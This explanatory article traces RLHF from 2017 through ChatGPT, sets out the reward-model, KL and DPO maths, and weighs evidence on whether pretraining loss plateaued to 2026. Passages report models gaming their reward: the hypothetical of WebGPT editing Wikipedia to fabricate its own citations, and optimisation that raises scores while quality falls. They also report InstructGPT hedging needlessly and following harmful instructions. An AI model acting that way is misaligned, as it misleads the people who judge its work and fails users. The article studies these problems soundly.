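# Scaling reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn language models into assistants that act

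## Base models and how human judgements train them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and developers have since used some version of it to train most leading assistants. A common explanation is that developers scaled RLHF up because pretraining, the older and much larger stage of training, had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Assessing that explanation requires some history and a clear idea of what each kind of training does to a model.

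### What a base model does with a request

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it outputs a probability for every possible next one. Pretraining adjusts the model until it does this well over a very large body of text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The product is a base model. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is its average surprise at text that was not in the training set:

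loss = − average of log p(next token, given the tokens before it)

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

That number doesn't measure how useful a model is to anybody. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is plausible text. An assistant replies that the capital is Paris. The book also gives two real models the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes off topic with text about John McCain, calendar trivia and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates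 of his two terms and stops.

Both models had learned the fact, but only one treated the words as a request. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

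OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by clever prompting. OpenAI's reason was that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach the model anything new. This argument rests on the relative amounts of training, not on an experiment, and it covers only the post-training (all training after pretraining) of that time.

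### From example answers to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT with the procedure that became standard, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example responses to about 13,000 prompts, many of them sent by real customers. This step keeps the next-token prediction objective and changes only the text, and after enough of this training the model answers requests instead of continuing them.

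But imitation only pushes the model towards one response, token by token, and cannot mark another response as worse. Good examples are also expensive to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is the practical reason for using comparisons.

Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they fed in all the pairs from a prompt together.

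The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a different ending. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the conversion: engineers attach a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, the score r. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects such scores to human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

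Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person would choose A is about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the gap enters the formula. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

To train the reward model, developers minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

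Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the labellers' choices about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for labellers whose judgements were not used in training. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people, which no reward model can eliminate through training.

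The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists ways in which real preferences fail to fit a single score. They change while people label, they depend on framing, and they mix many qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, that the score has to combine. For complicated material, they can even be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will reproduce their choices.

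### The objective, and what the penalty does

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, and it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π from π₀)

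where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy shifts its weight onto responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of moving.

Training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model because the reward model learned from responses that resembled the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable on responses that differ from these. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Without the penalty, overoptimisation starts sooner, and the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

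The objective has an exact solution, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give in this form:

optimal π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With some algebra, the objective for a given prompt becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from this optimum. Since log Z(x) does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence is never negative, the policy maximizes the objective by matching the optimum exactly.

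Take answers A and B again, with scores 2 and 1, and suppose the starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%.

| | Starting model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Probability of B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Average score | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| KL divergence from start | 0 | 0.11 | 1.27 |

The odds of A against B start at 1 to 4. The formula multiplies them by e, about 2.7, when β = 1, and by e⁴, about 55, when β = 0.25. With β = 1, the policy still gives B, the lower-scoring answer, most of the time, and this is the best it can do after the penalty. A policy that always gave A would score 2 but have a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is less than the unchanged model's 1.20.

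Because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities, it can't produce a response whose starting probability is zero. When β = 1, a response that starts out a million times less likely than another needs a reward about 14 points higher to become equally likely. The formula therefore describes a method that reweights what a model could already produce, which fits OpenAI's description of unlocking fairly well. The fit is not exact, because a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on some requests changes its answers to others.

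### How the model actually changes

Nobody can compute that optimum directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Developers approach it by trial. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, a frozen copy of the starting model supplies π₀ for the penalty, and a small update follows. Then the cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the core of the update, the policy gradient, in a form that comes down to this:

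change in θ ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y|x)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient term, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction to move them to make response y more likely. Ψ measures how good the response was, usually relative to the average. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely and a negative Ψ makes it less likely, so the policy learns from both good and bad attempts.

In the example, the average score at the start is 1.2. Ψ is +0.8 when the policy produces A and −0.2 when it produces B, so A becomes more likely. As it does, the penalty reduces A's advantage, because the reward in training is r − β(log π − log π₀). With β = 1, once A has reached 40%, its net reward is 2 − 0.70 and B's is 1 + 0.30. Both equal 1.30, so neither answer scores above the average and the policy stops changing.

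InstructGPT did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and needs another network, the value model, to estimate at each token how well a response is going. Later developers often dropped the value model and used simpler variants such as group-relative policy optimisation, which is now popular for reasoning tasks.

### Direct preference optimisation

All this machinery is costly, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way round much of it. Their starting point is the exact solution above, which they rearrange to give the score in terms of the policy:

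r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Subtract one from the other and the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What is left is a loss on human comparisons that mentions no reward model:

loss = − log sigmoid(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

The example illustrates this. At β = 1, A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 0.70. B's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, which gives −0.30. The difference is 1, exactly the gap between the two scores. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model, and training it requires only a set of comparisons and ordinary gradient descent, with no sampling.

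Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) did as well as PPO or better, but they tested it only on small models (up to 6 billion parameters) and narrow tasks (controlling sentiment, summarising and short dialogue). Lambert, who trained several well-known open models with DPO, estimates that it gives about 80% or more of the final performance for far less cost and trouble, but writes in the RLHF Book that full reinforcement learning still performs better. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different data. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which Chi and colleagues call the offline setting. In the online setting, people or a scoring model keep judging the newest policy's responses.

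### Other rewards, and longer tasks

The policy-gradient formula is the same wherever Ψ comes from. In RLHF proper, the reward comes from human comparisons, usually through a reward model. With AI feedback, a model makes the judgements instead of a person, generally under written principles or instructions, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. This is now so common that the term RLHF is often used even when the feedback isn't human. Lambert notes that much of the feedback today comes from AI, although the RLHF Book also reports that leading labs still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

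A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's output, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running tests on code. This removes one source of error, because no model has to predict what people will prefer. But a check covers only what its writer thought to test, and many requests, such as one for a kind reply to a nervous speaker, have no result that a program can check.

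The discussion so far has assumed one prompt and one response, but many tasks take more steps. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* gives the example of a user who wants the research papers in a downloads folder moved elsewhere and renamed by date. A model can't do this by writing text alone, so it needs tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes into its output, giving the name of a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a model that repeats this process, choosing an action and receiving the result, until the task is done.

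A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. In ordinary RLHF it is a single response, but for an agent it includes every action and every result, so one rollout may contain 2 tool calls and the next 200. Developers exclude the tools' output from the update because the policy did not generate it. Assigning credit to individual steps is harder, because there is often only one reward, at the end. The simplest version of the update then applies the same Ψ to the step that solved the problem and to the mistakes before it.

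### What "scaling RLHF" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five different things, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the others.

Scaling can mean collecting more comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, while the 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs. More data improves the estimate of the scores, up to a point, but it doesn't resolve circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) or disagreements between people.

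Scaling can mean running more rounds of training. Ouyang and colleagues describe how developers can collect new comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model on them and then train a new policy. This trains the reward model on the kind of response the policy now produces. The new judgements make an extra round worthwhile, and repetition alone adds less than it seems to. If a developer uses each round's policy as the starting model for the next but keeps the same scores, four rounds at β = 1 produce exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.25.

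The reward model can be scaled up separately from the policy, but OpenAI chose not to do this early on. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

More optimisation means running more updates against the same reward model, or using a smaller β. In the worked example this raises the average score from 1.40 to 1.93, but whether the answers are better depends entirely on whether the scores are right. This option needs the least human labour of the five and is the most prone to overoptimisation.

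Lastly, RLHF can be scaled to more kinds of task. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and nearly half of the customer requests asked for open-ended writing. Adding code, tool use and long tasks changes how people judge the outputs as much as how the model is trained. A labeller can rank two short stories in a few minutes, but to rank two attempts at repairing a large program, each with 200 tool calls, somebody has to work out which repair is correct.

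## The first assistants trained on human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

Researchers first used the method on tasks that a person could judge in seconds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software for goals that nobody knew how to write down as a reward. One of their examples is a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can tell whether the robot has done this well, but it is very hard to write a formula that judges it from the robot's sensor readings.

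In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), people compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called it a tie or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to predict rewards that accounted for these choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, while the policy trained on the predicted rewards. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

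On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On Atari games, results were uneven with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

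Researchers used RLHF to train agents before they used it to train chatbots, and they did it cheaply. Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the rest.

People had to keep giving feedback throughout training, though. When the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Its reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and had learned it from play that no longer resembled the agent's.

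### From style to summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and added the KL penalty that later projects kept. Labellers picked the best of four possible continuations of a passage. Training the model on simple matters of style took very little data. When the model was trained on 5,000 judgements, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Training on 20,000 judgements brought no clear improvement.

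Summarization was harder. After training on 60,000 judgements, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries. Copying did make the summaries accurate, and the researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 6 of 30 from the untrained model. But they suspected that labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge summaries. Researchers and labellers chose the same option less than half the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers and 25% by chance.

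A programming error in the same project reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the lowest-rated text while keeping it fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much of their effort into the labelling. Instead of collecting judgements continuously, they sent labellers large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. (These were choices between two summaries, where chance gives 50%, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one.)

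The resulting dataset had 64,832 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the summaries of the larger 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time. This model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it was trained only on Reddit posts.

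This was good evidence that comparisons could improve a model more than a tenfold increase in size, at least on one task. It was weaker evidence that comparisons beat demonstrations, because the labelling took thousands of hours and Stiennon and colleagues could not collect an equal amount of carefully written summaries for a fair test. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation its scores eventually ran opposite to people's preferences. Later researchers described this effect with scaling laws.

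### WebGPT: human feedback for a model that acts

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) went back to training an agent, this time a language model that used a web browser. It had to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as why certain words count as "bad", in a paragraph or so with references.

The browser consisted entirely of text. At each step the software gave GPT-3 a written summary containing the question, the part of the page at the cursor and a record of past actions, and the model replied with a command. It could:

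- search Bing or follow a link
- scroll, go back or find a phrase on the page
- quote a passage, which the software saved as a reference
- stop and answer, or stop because the question was nonsense or too controversial.

Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model stopped or reached its limit of at most 100 actions, the software showed it the question and the saved quotations, and it wrote the answer. The team removed Reddit and Quora from the search results to keep the model from copying answers.

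A base model can't operate such a browser because it has never seen the commands. Contractors therefore answered questions themselves, using a version of the browser with buttons, and produced 6,209 demonstrations for the model to imitate. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model answers. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree, and the busiest five provided about half the data.

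A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of about 5,100 hours of work. Each comparison took at least 120 times as long as one of the video-clip judgements of 2017. Checking the facts independently would have taken even longer, so contractors instead judged whether each claim was supported by a trustworthy reference or was common knowledge. This made the work feasible, but it also rewarded a model for finding convincing quotations, whether or not they fairly represented the evidence. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and expected it to grow as models became more capable.

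Contractors compared the answers and their references. They did not rate individual searches and clicks, so their preferences affected the browsing only through the answers and references it produced.

The team used the reward model in two ways: for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, in which the model answers a question n times and the answer the reward model scores highest is returned. Selection needs no further training, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. The team applied both methods to a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been trained to imitate demonstrations. People preferred answers from best-of-64 selection to the original model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods did little better than selection alone.

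Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can judge the results with hindsight. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from policies that used imitation or selection, so reinforcement learning was more likely to produce answers that it misjudged. This explanation fits the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, when choosing the best of 64 answers, while the team let it reach about 12 for the largest reinforcement-learning policy.

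The best WebGPT model, an early success for human feedback on a model that acts, used no reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the team removed references to make the two look more alike. The 56% result is more informative because the demonstrators and the model used the same browser and worked to similar criteria. A model that only imitated the demonstrators should win about half the time at best, unless it was more consistent than they were, so WebGPT's use of human comparisons probably accounts for the rest.

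WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test for common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether a dream and a wish will bring success, it relied on a poor source and answered that thought can make wishes come true.

More data helped more reliably than a larger model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 0.4. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score by 0.13, which corresponds to a win rate of only 53% over the earlier version under the Bradley-Terry formula.

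Nakano and colleagues also noted that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might learn to edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. No demonstrator had done this, but reinforcement learning would probably reward it if the model happened to try it. They judged the actual risk very low, because the browser only let the model run searches and follow existing links.

### InstructGPT and its alignment tax

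WebGPT learned one kind of job. InstructGPT had to deal with whatever OpenAI's customers typed. At first there was a shortage of suitable prompts, since people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which did not follow them well. Labellers therefore wrote the first instructions themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on them, and customers who tried that model in a web interface supplied most of the later prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used three training sets:

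| Purpose | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None beyond the prompt |

The largest source of customer prompts thus went into the stage that needed no labelling.

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Its screening test checked, among other things, whether they could spot sensitive content and whether they ranked responses as the researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged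 that the model learned the preferences of these labellers and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, and that neither group was representative of people in general. But labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples, so good prompting could supply some of the improvement. Labellers also preferred the full InstructGPT 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate example responses. This comparison is the most useful for judging RLHF, because both models had already learned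 to answer requests.

The labellers were judging how well each model answered requests, so these results don't mean that the small model knew more than one over a hundred times its size. The test prompts also came from people using instruction-following models, which could have been unfair to GPT-3, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Researchers later measured such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement.

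Fine-tuning took little compute, in line with OpenAI's figure of less than 2% of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, sustained for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the largest model took 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. These figures leave out the labellers' time, but Ouyang and colleagues also described the cost of collecting the data as a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They concluded that, for the time being, increasing this kind of spending was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' language tasks.

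After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. The paper calls this an "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. A high tax would give developers a reason to keep using models without such training.

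Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going. During reinforcement learning they mixed in ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text, which added one term to the usual RLHF objective:

γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the added term. The team used eight examples of pretraining text for every response in reinforcement learning. Adding this text made the drop in scores smaller on every benchmark where performance had fallen, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the responses about as much as before.

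A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining mix. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while the pretraining mix covers the much wider range of text from which the model learned its other skills.

Besides following instructions better, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. It could also often answer questions about code or respond in languages other than English, although its training data contained little of either. The authors showed this with selected examples and did not measure it.

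InstructGPT also picked up some bad habits from training on comparisons. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model suggested reasons instead of questioning the premise. It also followed most harmful instructions, because labellers had put helpfulness first during training. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

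### Helpful and harmless, with fresh feedback every week

Anthropic tried to train models to be both helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare pairs of responses, with separate data for each quality. For the harmlessness data, workers wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, a practice known as red-teaming (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Models trained on both sets were much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone.

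Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human judgements. This schedule was a compromise between the continuous collection that had caused trouble in 2019 and a single fixed dataset.

They also found a regularity in training: the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. On that rule, doubling the gain in reward means moving four times as far, as KL divergence measures it. The exact solution to the RLHF objective has the same shape for small moves. If V is the variance of the scores under the starting model, the gain in average score is about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²), which together give

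gain in score ≈ √(2 × V × KL)

In the earlier example with answers A and B, V is 0.16 and the KL divergence at β = 1 is 0.11. The formula predicts a gain of 0.19, and the actual gain is 0.20. Both figures measure only the change in the reward model's score.

Small models did worse on standard language benchmarks after RLHF, but Anthropic's larger models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, held steady or improved. Bai and colleagues also found that the training combined well with specialised skills such as Python coding and summarising. RLHF therefore did not always impose an alignment tax, and a more capable base model seemed better able to learn the new behaviour without losing existing abilities.

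### ChatGPT and the cheap final step

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

Those differences made the model conversational. Human trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. For the comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning with PPO. The base model came from the GPT-3.5 series and, according to OpenAI, had finished training in early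 2022.

Besides RLHF, ChatGPT had a newer base model than the original GPT-3, training on dialogue and a free chat interface, so its popularity doesn't show how much each change contributed. The controlled comparisons in the InstructGPT work are better evidence for RLHF.

By the end of 2022, developers had good reason to believe that an inexpensive final training step could make a model much more useful, even if pretraining was still producing gains. Ouyang and colleagues argued that making models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent, because pretraining has a different objective. In the 2020 summarisation work, the larger model trained with feedback clearly beat the smaller one, so a developer who could afford both a bigger base model and human feedback had reason to want both.

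## Whether pretraining plateaued, 2023 to 2026

The claim that pretraining plateaued can mean that developers stopped putting more compute into it, that the pretraining loss stopped falling, or that a lower loss stopped making models more useful. Each can be true without the others. For example, a better training algorithm can lower the loss without more compute.

Outsiders long had to guess whether pretraining had plateaued, because AI companies rarely publish their models' losses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI better. Anthropic published its figures twelve days later.

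### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki gives rounded losses for the older models, and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), has more exact figures for several later ones:

| Model | Year | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
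| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e^(−loss). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only by about 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, two years later. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference in Pachocki's graph even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5 being larger, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

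The loss of OpenAI's models did stall, at least on this test. But the series covers the base models that OpenAI chose to train, and a company can keep using an old one because of cost or speed. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same base. OpenAI still got a clearly lower loss when it pretrained a larger model, GPT-4.5, which it released in the middle of the flat period.

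In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimated how sharply the trend changed by fitting two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra and Denain work, gives a range of about 4 to 10 times for the speed-up, according to 机器之心.

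The ratio depends partly on where the slow period begins. METR's first line starts with GPT-3.5, so it includes the large drop to GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by only about 0.004 a year. The second line covers less than a year, so it is a weak basis for predicting 2027.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. A LessWrong user, gw, reached a similar view from public information, arguing in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra or a model on the same base followed five or six months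 later, which left time for another large training run of three or four months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is definitely true. If it is right, the flat period reflects one company's trouble with large training runs more than a limit of pretraining.

### Could the shape be a measurement error?

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer, which makes each one harder to predict.

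Suppose the new tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement, even though the loss barely changed from GPT-4. The objection is therefore serious for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but it can't explain why the loss was flat from GPT-4o to o3, or why it fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

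Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = loss × number of tokens / (number of bytes × log 2)

The text has the same number of bytes however anyone cuts it up, so models with different tokenisers become comparable.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small sample makes each loss a less reliable measure of how well the model predicts code in general. But all the models predicted the same text, so unusually hard text would tend to raise all the losses together and would not by itself produce a sudden drop in 2026.

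The choice of text is a bigger worry. If OpenAI trained its later models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss would fall faster on this test than on ordinary writing. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they were trained on.

Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokeniser, and got a loss of 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that another company can use the test, but a result from one model isn't enough to confirm a trend.

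Anthropic's series is a better check because it uses different data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean its models are better.

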